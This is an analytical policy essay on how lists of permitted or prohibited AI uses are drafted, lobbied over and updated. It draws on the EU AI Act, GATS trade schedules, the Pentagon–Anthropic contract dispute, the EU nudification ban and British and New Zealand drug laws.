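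The European Commission replies in *Services and investment in EU trade deals* that even under a ratchet clause, governments can tighten rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign firms. It adds that they can protect a sector in advance with an Annex II reservation, as the EU did for water.

This works well for services that a government knows it may want back, but it helps little with those it failed to reserve. Equal treatment is not always enough either, because a promise of market access also rules out monopolies and limits on the number of suppliers. A government that brought a service back as a public monopoly could therefore break its promise without favouring any private firm. In the gambling case, the WTO's judges treated a total ban as a limit of zero suppliers. A government that had opened its computer services without reservation might likewise have to defend a complete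 ban on an AI service, perhaps as a way to protect public morals.

### What makes an AI permission hard to withdraw

A national licensing law would not normally contain a ratchet clause, which bars officials from tightening a rule once they have loosened it. Other laws may still prevent them from tightening the list. Tightening may also be difficult if people have come to depend on a permitted use or if officials cannot control some copies of a model.

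A law passed by one legislature can stop another from tightening its rules. In June 2026 the lawmakers who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act released a draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these would have included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people use models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

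Congress could repeal such an override at any time, but a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would first have to persuade Congress to act.

Legislators can also make tightening harder by exempting products already on sale. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. This rewards companies for launching early and changing little. The prohibitions in Article 5 have no such exemption, so the EU can still ban an existing product.

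People can come to depend on a permitted use even if nobody has promised that it will stay legal. Suppose a use is worth $2 million a month to its customers, and officials discover that it does $2.5 million of damage a month to other people. If the use were new, they should refuse it. But if existing customers would have to spend $30 million to replace it, a ban that saves society $0.5 million a month would take five years to pay for itself. Money that investors have already spent should not count, because it is gone whatever officials decide.

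American regulators faced this problem with e-cigarettes, which had been on sale for about a decade when the FDA began requiring approval in 2016. The agency left existing products on the market while their makers prepared applications, and by the deadline in September 2020 companies had applied for more than six million products. In 2022 the FDA ordered Juul, one of the best-known brands, off the market. It suspended the order within weeks and approved Juul's products in 2025. New evidence may have justified the approval, but Juul's products stayed on sale throughout.

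Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so officials have good reason to let a developer run the model on its own computers for a time before allowing it to publish the weights.

Suppose that publishing a model for download a year earlier is worth $200 million. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that a year of supervised use would reveal an ability that could do $20 billion of damage if anyone could download the model. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of $400 million, twice what it costs. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $100 million and waiting is not worth it. This assumes that testers or customers would notice the ability during the year.

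### Do prohibitions accumulate?

Companies have the opposite worry, that a prohibition will stay in force after the reason for it has gone. The growing list of prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act gives this worry some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained four: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police. The Act adopted in 2024 had eight, adding bans on predicting crimes from personal profiles alone, scraping facial images indiscriminately, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The July 2026 amendment raised the total to ten.

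Legislators kept all four original bans and widened some of them. The ban on social scoring, for example, now applies to companies as well as public authorities.

However, four of the six additions came while the Act was still a draft. Only the other two are evidence about a list already in force, and two years is a short time to judge whether legislators will delete old bans. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a complete ban on live biometric identification in public spaces, but it had to accept exceptions for the police. The 2026 amendment that added the newest bans also delayed the duties for systems on the high-risk list by 16 months.

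China's nationwide list of restrictions on foreign investment, by contrast, shrank by more than half between 2017 and 2024. Foreign manufacturers wanted the restrictions removed, and the government wanted their investment. A ban on nudification apps would probably face less pressure of this kind, because few companies would campaign openly to sell them.

The AI Act also makes its high-risk list harder to shorten. The Commission may remove a use only if that use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The second condition resembles a ratchet clause, but it protects the public instead of foreign investors.

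### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. The override in the June 2026 draft had one, so after three years states could have regulated AI development again without persuading Congress to repeal anything. A sunset clause on a ban would instead help the companies the ban restrained, because their allies would only have to block its renewal. A US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed this way in September 2004.

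Legislators may also renew a rule without learning much about how it is used. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 permanent and renewed the other two for a limited time. The public did not learn until 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that officials were using one of those two to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Reviewers of an AI law could be just as badly informed about the employer's search for a whistleblower.

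Sunset clauses can also put a useful law at risk for reasons unrelated to the law itself. A 2015 law lets American companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. The June 2026 draft would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035.

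A scheduled review avoids this danger, since the rule stays in force while officials examine it. The Commission must consider each year whether Article 5 and the high-risk list need changing. But it can decide that they don't, and legislators may never adopt a change it recommends to Article 5.

A regulator could also put an expiry date on the permission itself. It might allow author identification for two years, only on the developer's own computers, and require a report on who had used it before deciding whether to renew. Investors would know from the start that the permission might end, so they could hardly complain that the regulator had broken a promise. But historians might have built their research around the tool by then, and refusing to renew the permission would hurt them as much as a ban. An expiry date would also be useless if the developer were allowed to publish the weights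 before it arrived.

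## Lobbying over what goes on the list

Whenever officials add or amend an entry or let a permission expire, somebody stands to gain or lose money and so has a reason to lobby. Under a negative list, companies whose business is forbidden, or soon might be, ask officials to delete an entry, narrow it or add an exception. Under a positive list, each company wants approval for its own product and may also want its rivals to wait.

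### Approval for one firm, delay for another

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over who enters the market is among the most valuable things a government can give them. From 1938, a new American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board. By 1971, the board had not let any new company onto the main long-distance routes. Congress dismantled the system in 1978.

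Drug approval gives companies a subtler way to delay rivals. Anyone may petition the FDA to look more closely at a pending application. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016) studied petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that concerned pending applications, mostly for generic drugs. Brand-name manufacturers filed 92% of them, and the FDA granted only 8%. Even a failed petition can be profitable, because the company selling the original drug earns much more each month it has no cheaper competitor. Under a positive list for AI, an established developer could likewise ask for more tests on a rival's author-identification service.

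Companies have less reason to lobby alone against an entry on a negative list, because deleting it helps all of them. Suppose ten companies would each gain $3 million if officials legalised a forbidden use, and the campaign would cost $5 million. Together they would gain $30 million, but none would pay for the campaign alone. Under a positive list, a single company that expected $20 million from an approval would pay the $5 million itself. The reluctance to lobby alone protects a negative list less in AI than in most industries, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they can easily share the cost.

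Stigler tested his theory on licences and on restrictions, such as the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could not yet compete. Organised groups could thus shape prohibitions as well as licences.

### Ships and films

Industries that fear foreign competition lobby for reservations in trade agreements. The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in the United States and mostly owned and crewed by Americans. Shipyards, shipowners and seafarers' unions have defended it ever since. In negative-list agreements such as the one with Australia, the United States has reserved the right to adopt any measure on maritime transport. The industry thus got an Annex II reservation, the stronger kind,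 which allows new restrictions.

Under GATS, the shipping industry needed no entry. The United States made no offer in the special talks on maritime transport, which governments suspended in 1996, and left the sector off its schedule.

European film-makers have been just as successful. The EU made no commitment on audiovisual services in GATS. When the EU was preparing for trade talks with the United States in 2013, France threatened to block them unless films and television were left out, and directors across Europe signed a petition in support. That June, the member states removed the sector from the Commission's negotiating mandate.

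Both industries got what they wanted under both kinds of list. But the negative list made the result easier to see, because a reader can find the maritime reservation in the text, whereas a sector might be missing from a GATS schedule for many reasons.

### The filter in the high-risk list

Companies that could not keep a use off the AI Act's high-risk list could still try to change what listing meant. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, recalls that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications, an estimate meant to answer critics who feared overregulation. Over the next three years, legislators allowed more and more listed systems to avoid the high-risk label.

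| Date | Which systems on the list count as high-risk |
|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission | All of them |
| December 2022, national governments | All except those whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to cause significant risk |
| June 2023, Parliament | Only those that pose a significant risk; a provider claiming otherwise must notify an authority, which has three months to object |
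| 2024, final Act | All except those that pose no significant risk, such as systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks; the provider decides, but systems that profile people always count |

In September 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations asked legislators to restore the Commission's version. They blamed the change on lobbying by technology companies and warned that providers would judge their own products. The final text addressed part of their complaint through the rule on profiling, but dropped the three-month check Parliament had wanted.

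There was also a respectable argument for the filter, since a program that only converts job applications into a standard format probably doesn't need the same controls as one that ranks the applicants. The sequence of drafts therefore shows that companies got something they had asked for, but it doesn't show that legislators agreed because of the request.

### General-purpose models

Kutterer, who had earlier worked on EU policy for Microsoft, calls the regulation of these models "one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" in the final negotiations. OpenAI made the best-documented request. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Time magazine published the following June, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have put systems on the high-risk list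 if people could mistake their text or images for human work. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include that amendment.

Lobbying continued after the vote. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter that month against Parliament's rules for foundation models. The French start-up Mistral had help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was one of its advisers and shareholders. In November, France was one of three governments that tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

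The companies still lost the main argument, because the Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. They had more success keeping those models off the high-risk list, where the duties would have been much more detailed.

### Exceptions for the police

Most of those lobbying for exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification were governments. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let police use it to find suspects in any of 32 types of offence, taken from the rules on European arrest warrants, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. Parliament wanted no exceptions, but the December 2023 compromise kept this one, cutting the list to 16 offences and raising the sentence threshold to four years.

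Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in January 2025, citing internal documents, that France had led the governments pressing for wider exceptions, including for national security. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments were writing rules for their own police forces and armies, and unlike companies, they had votes in the negotiation.

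### Six risks become four

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from November 2024, named six systemic risks: the four in the final code, plus large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, automated research was no longer a separate risk, and discrimination had moved from the mandatory list to a second list of risks "for potential consideration".

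Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law legislators had already agreed on. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that large developers had been invited to special workshops with the drafters, while most of the roughly 1,000 participants had far less access.

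The drafters, who were independent experts, had a legal reason for the change. As Kutterer notes, a systemic risk under the Act must be specific to models with high-impact capabilities. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one, whereas only a very capable model is likely to help design a pathogen. The final code, published that July, partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights when they search for other systemic risks.

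### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

A powerful customer can demand changes to a negative list in a private contract without persuading a legislature. By January 2026 the policy for the American military's use of Anthropic's Claude models allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

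In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until the afternoon of the 27th to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

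The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the news site Zeale. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds that a military cannot plan properly if it depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

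In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military makes military decisions. But he argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that on surveillance "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's last draft had made "virtually no progress" on either use.

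If mass surveillance were already illegal in every form, Parnell's department would have lost nothing by leaving the prohibition on it in the contract. The department's objection to letting Anthropic decide which operations counted as surveillance was stronger. The two sides could have resolved that objection by defining the term, and they exchanged drafts for three months, but the people such surveillance would affect had no part in the talks.

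On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and had kept negotiating for a contract after calling Anthropic a danger. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling protects a company that refuses to delete the two prohibitions, but not the prohibitions themselves.

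A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

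Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former judges, retired officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and technology trade associations. It lists one supporting the government, filed by Thayer.

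The Pentagon has largely got what it wanted anyway. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A customer doesn't need to get an entry deleted if another developer will sell without it. A prohibition in public law would bind every supplier, which would make it harder to avoid but also give the government a reason to lobby against it.

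### What companies spend

In mandatory quarterly filings for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on US federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries in the EU's transparency register and found that 733 technology companies and associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying, a third more than in 2023.

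These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so Meta's figure includes children's safety, privacy and competition law as well as AI. American filings name the bills and issues but don't divide the money among them. Neither register shows how much a company spent lobbying over a particular entry on the list.

The figures also exclude spending on election campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That gift was more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. By then, investors and executives opposed to strict state laws had put far more into a rival group, Leading the Future.

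### Is either list easier to capture?

Nobody has compared lobbying in the same industry under both kinds of list. The evidence on lists of what is permitted comes mainly from airlines and medicines, while the AI cases mostly concern prohibitions and lists of special duties. Industries got much of what they wanted in both sets of cases, so neither kind of list is safe from lobbying.

A list of permitted uses probably gives individual companies more opportunities to lobby, because officials have to decide on every new use, not just harmful ones. Each approval would be worth a great deal to the applicant, and its rivals would gain from delay. But a bad approval lets through only one product, while deleting an item from a list of prohibitions legalises that use for everyone.

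Lobbying to keep a use off a negative list is also harder to detect than lobbying for an exception. Readers can find an exception by comparing drafts, as with the filter for high-risk systems, but a use that officials were persuaded never to propose appears in no draft. A regulated firm can also write the first list itself, as Anthropic did with the four catastrophic risks described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and then with its draft bill. Lobbying to keep a rival's product off a positive list is hard to detect too, since a refusal to approve it can look like ordinary caution.

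The choice of list also affects who is harmed when a group has no one lobbying for it. Whistleblowers are scattered and often don't know they are at risk, so they are unlikely to campaign for a ban on author identification. A negative list leaves them unprotected if nobody else lobbies for the ban, while a positive list shuts out the historians if no company finds their use profitable enough to apply for. A legislature that expects both groups to be badly represented should therefore care more about which group's loss would be worse than about which list attracts more lobbyists.

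### Lobbying after the law has passed

An open-ended duty, such as reasonable care, has no list of entries that companies can lobby to delete, but critics object that companies will instead lobby the officials who decide what the duty means. The Volcker Rule in American banking law is good evidence for this objection. Congress passed the rule in 2010 to ban banks from trading on their own account, but left regulators to work out the details. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec examined the regulators' records of meetings about the rule over the following year or so. Banks, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for about 93% of the participation, and public interest groups, unions, researchers and everyone else for about 7%.

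Much of the public stopped paying attention once the law passed, and the same would probably happen with AI. But a company that wins a favourable interpretation gains less than one that gets a prohibition deleted, because a later official can interpret the same duty more strictly, or a court can reject the lenient interpretation, without new legislation. Companies can use this flexibility too, and they can usually afford to return to the regulator more often than anyone else.

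A single lobbying victory over the list matters less when developers also have a general duty to look for risks. Discrimination is no longer on the code's mandatory list, but developers must still look for threats to fundamental rights. However, each developer judges for itself whether such a threat is systemic, and the public may see only a summary of its report to the AI Office, if anything. Civil society groups could compare drafts of the code and object to discrimination's removal from the list, but they would find it much harder to object to an assessment they had never read.

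## How lists are updated, and how long it takes

A company that loses an argument over a list can try again at the next revision, but people harmed by an unlisted use have to wait until then for the list to change. Some laws let an official change a list within weeks. Under GATS, a change may depend on more than 100 governments reaching an agreement on agriculture.

### Trade schedules from the 1990s

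Each government writes its own GATS schedule and may add commitments at any time. In practice governments save them for negotiating rounds, because a country that opens a market outside a round has less to offer in the next one. The treaty required a new round to start by January 2000. According to Adlung and Mamdouh, governments took until March 2001 to agree on how to negotiate. The services talks then became part of the Doha Round, a wider negotiation in which nothing was final until governments had agreed on everything. Governments submitted 71 initial offers and 31 revised ones, mostly between 2003 and 2006. At a meeting in July 2008 about 30 ministers signalled that they would go further, but the round stalled soon afterwards over a dispute about protecting farmers from imports, and the offers never took effect.

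Most founding members therefore still have the commitments they made in the early 1990s, except those they improved in the 1997 talks on telecommunications and finance. Adlung (2015), in *The Trade in Services Agreement (TISA) and Its Compatibility with GATS*, described the schedules as mostly two decades old at the time.

Many entries were badly drafted from the start. *Fog in GATS Commitments* (Adlung, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) cites an earlier finding that more than a quarter of the limitations in the market-access column did not match any restriction the treaty defines. For instance, a government might have listed a minimum capital requirement, which GATS does not count as a limit on market access. Inexperience explains some of this. Adlung and colleagues suspect that some governments also preferred vague entries because they left more room for manoeuvre, and that ministries insisted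 on seeing their own laws in the schedule whether or not they belonged there.

Adlung and Mamdouh estimate that close to 20% of commitments have drafting flaws. The rules of the Doha Round let governments correct flawed entries without changing their substance, but Adlung, Morrison and colleagues (2012) found that few did. New flaws in the offers would have almost cancelled out the corrections.

Governments have sometimes got around the deadlock. In February 2024 dozens of them put new rules on licensing procedures into effect by adding the rules to their own schedules. *Scheduling Is the Ace in the Hole* (2025) notes that groups of trading nations have improvised agreements among themselves since the days of GATT. This works for promises, which a government can make alone. A group of countries could likewise agree to ban an AI use at home, but could not bind other countries.

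AI laws will contain drafting flaws too, and officials need a way to fix them that does not depend on agreement on substantive changes. The EU made a few technical corrections to the AI Act in July 2026, but only because legislators were already amending it for other reasons.

### Two speeds in the AI Act

The Commission can change the AI Act's high-risk list, Annex III, by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers legislators have given it. It may add a use only if the use falls within one of the list's eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the change takes effect sooner.

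Employment is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could add an employer's use of AI to identify a whistleblower. A company's use of the same model to unmask its critics online would probably fall outside all eight. Only legislators can add a ninth area. The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the Act's review clause, requires the Commission to report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether they should.

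The European Commission sets a high bar for new entries, even within the eight areas. In its first annual review of both lists, it wrote that "technological novelty or public concern" was not enough to justify an entry, which required a demonstrable risk. One government and many members of the public had raised AI companions and mental-health chatbots. The Commission agreed that most of these fit no listed use, but decided to collect more evidence before proposing anything. This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless rules, though it means some people have to be harmed before a use is listed.

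Article 5 can be changed only by new legislation, and the yearly review that might prompt a change can be slow. For the first review, the Commission questioned governments in May and June 2025, took public comments until mid-July and examined incidents reported up to the end of May. It adopted the report on 20 May 2026. Most of the governments that replied thought it was too early to change either list.

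### How the EU banned nudification apps

DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, appeared in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The app's developer withdrew it within days, but others copied it. Legislators nevertheless left such apps off the list of prohibitions they adopted in 2024.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It did not include a ban on nudification. At the end of December, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

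Members of the European Parliament responded through the Omnibus. A group of 57 had pressed for an explicit ban, and on 11 March 2026 lawmakers agreed to include one, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) records that national governments settled their position on the package two days later. Parliament approved its position by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* dates the final vote to 16 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

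Legislators thus reached a deal a little over four months after the scandal, and companies then had almost seven more months before the ban applied. This was fast by EU standards, since the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. But the ban benefited from being added to the Omnibus, which was already under way and had its own deadline. The Omnibus was meant to postpone the duties for high-risk systems before they took effect on 2 August 2026. If a use causes a scandal when no suitable bill is under way, banning it would probably take longer.

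The annual review played little part. Negotiators had agreed to close the "potential regulatory gap" on intimate deepfakes 13 days before the Commission reported it. People had complained about such images in the 2025 consultation, and the Commission had also found them among the incidents it examined, all of which predated the Grok scandal.

The first restrictions on Grok came much sooner than the ban. X initially limited the image tool to paying subscribers, then stopped all users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing (Kolirin, *Europe opens major probe into Elon Musk's X after outcry*). On 26 January, about a month after the scandal began, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Officials could act then because the Act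 requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, an open-ended duty that doesn't depend on a list of forbidden features.

Legislators wrote a similar duty into the new prohibition. The prohibition covers any AI system built to make such images, and any general-purpose system that can foreseeably make them if its provider has not taken adequate precautions. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these precautions. Since the precautions have to keep up with the state of the art, legislators won't need to amend the entry whenever someone finds a new way to trick a chatbot. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

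The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay also weakens the Commission's quicker procedure for now, because if the Commission had added a use to Annex III in the summer of 2026, providers would have had no high-risk duties for more than a year.

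### New drugs designed to escape the list

Chemists who make new recreational drugs look for gaps in the law by altering a banned molecule until it is legal again. AI companies could do something similar by training a model with slightly less computing power than a legal threshold, or by selling author identification under another name. Nobody designed nudification apps to exploit a gap in the AI Act, however.

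Britain bans drugs under a 1971 law that lists them individually or by chemical family. Mephedrone, a stimulant that sellers labelled as plant food, reached Europe by early 2008, and Britain banned it in April 2010. In official surveys of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales, the share who had used it in the past year fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 1.6% in 2012/13. But within weeks of the ban, sellers were offering naphyrone as a replacement, and Britain had to ban that too in July 2010. Listing whole families helped only for a time. Britain banned several families of synthetic cannabis in December 2009, then had to widen the definition in 2013 and again in 2016. Across Europe, the number of new drugs that authorities detected rose from 24 in 2009 to 101 in 2014.

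In May 2016 Britain reversed the default when the Psychoactive Substances Act made it a crime to supply almost any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, so it works much like a positive list. Drugs that were already illegal stayed under the 1971 law.

A Home Office review in 2018 found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 2.6% in the year before the Act to 1.2% in the year after it. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis remained common among prisoners and homeless people. Deaths involving new drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018.

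People still disputed what the Act covered. Government advisers decided that "poppers" fell outside the definition because they affect the brain only indirectly. Defendants who had sold nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, claimed that it was a medicine and therefore exempt, until the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2017. In November 2023 Britain added nitrous oxide to the older list, which made it illegal to possess for recreation as well as to sell.

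A New Zealand law that took effect in July 2013 banned the sale of any psychoactive product until its maker had shown that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. While regulators prepared the full approval system, they gave interim approval to more than 40 products already on the market. The number of shops selling them fell from several thousand to fewer than 200.

Reports of harm continued, and residents protested about the remaining shops. In May 2014, an election year, Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals. It also barred companies from using animal tests to show that a product was safe, which made the required evidence very hard to produce. An application cost about NZ$175,000 before any testing. Regulators fully approved no products in the following decade. Illegal synthetic cannabis stayed on sale, and the chief coroner linked it to at least 40 deaths in the year from June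 2017.

New Zealand's scheme became a ban, although its drafters had wanted a legal market. An AI law could also become a ban if it required proof of safety that no developer could provide.

Legislators in both countries could also describe the drugs in a sentence, because all of them affect the mind, and few people thought the public would lose much if the drugs disappeared. Harmful uses of AI share no such property, and a blanket ban on unlisted uses would stop the historian as well as the employer.

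### The delays compared

The table shows how long each change took. The answer depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Change | Who had to agree | Counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General revision of GATS schedules | All WTO members, as part of a wider deal | Deadline for starting talks, January 2000 | Unfinished after almost 27 years |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | European Parliament and national governments | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
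| EU ban on nudification apps | European Parliament and national governments | DeepNude, June 2019 | 7 years 5 months |
| The same ban | European Parliament and national governments | Grok scandal, end of December 2025 | 11 months |
| New use on the EU's high-risk list | Commission, if Parliament and governments don't object | Adoption of the delegated act | Up to 6 months, plus preparation; none proposed in the first review |
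| British ban on mephedrone | Ministers and Parliament, after expert advice | First European reports, early 2008 | About 2 years |
| British ban on naphyrone | Ministers and Parliament, after expert advice | Sale as a replacement, April 2010 | About 3 months |
| British temporary ban on methoxetamine | Ministers, with Parliament's approval afterwards | First report, November 2010 | 1 year 5 months |
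| Full approval of a drug in New Zealand | Regulator | Start of the scheme, July 2013 | None in the following decade |

Governments can revise a list more often. China, for example, shortened its nationwide list for foreign investors every year from 2018 to 2021.

AI companies release new models faster than most of these procedures can update a list. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate a developer would release three or four versions during an 11-month delay, and about ten in the time the EU took to apply duties to general-purpose models. But most new versions don't bring a new kind of harm, so legislators don't need to keep up with every release. If the EU had banned nudification in 2019, the ban would still have covered Grok, even though the technology had changed. A threshold for computing power goes out of date much faster,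 because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

The nudification ban shows that a slow procedure is only part of the problem. More than six years of the delay came before the scandal and less than one came after it. In the earlier cost comparison, where a ban took 11 months, the two lists cost the same when a harmful use did $9.8 million of damage a month. At 89 months, the time since DeepNude, that break-even point would fall to about $1.2 million a month.

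### Emergency listing

Since November 2011 British ministers have been able to ban a drug for up to 12 months while their advisers study it. They must consult the advisers first, but the order can take effect before Parliament votes on it and lapses after 40 days if Parliament does not approve it. Possession for personal use stays legal during the ban. Ministers first used the power against methoxetamine, a ketamine substitute that had been known in Britain since November 2010, a year before the power existed. They asked for advice in March 2012 and imposed the ban in early April.

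An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend the employer's use of author identification within weeks and leave the historian alone. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because they require a danger of imminent catastrophe. The regulator would also need the power to temporarily ban a single use of a model, because officials would hesitate to ban the whole model and disrupt millions of other customers.

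Officials can act too hastily, however. In July 1985 the United States used its own emergency power to ban MDMA, or ecstasy, which some psychiatrists were giving to patients. The following year an administrative judge recommended letting doctors keep using it, but the Drug Enforcement Administration permanently put it in the strictest category. An emergency ban's expiry date limits the damage from a mistake only if officials are willing to let the ban lapse.

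### Wider powers for the Commission

EU legislators could let the Commission add prohibitions to Article 5 by delegated act, as it can add uses to Annex III. Since November 2018 the Commission has been able to add substances to the EU's list of drugs in the same way, after a scientific assessment with fixed deadlines. Member states then have six months to ban the substance. Previously, national governments had to agree on each one.

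AI prohibitions need more care than drug bans because a chemical formula identifies a drug exactly, while the wording of an AI prohibition can decide whether thousands of lawful products stay on sale. Most of the text of the nudification ban deals with exceptions and boundaries, such as consent, medical images and what counts as realistic. These are political choices, and elected legislators should probably make them. The Commission could still use a delegated power to impose a temporary ban while legislators worked on a permanent one. Some other EU laws, including the one on food labelling, already allow a delegated act to apply at once in urgent cases, but the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the governments object.

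### Incident reports as triggers

A faster procedure helps only once somebody decides to use it, and incident reports could force that decision earlier. For its first review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 already bans or perhaps should ban.

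By that count, roughly 750 incidents were relevant to the list of prohibitions, but the Commission doesn't have to propose a change however many incidents occur. Legislators could set a number of independent reports of the same unlisted harm after which the Commission must publish a decision within, say, 60 days. It could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to give its reasons while the harm was recent.

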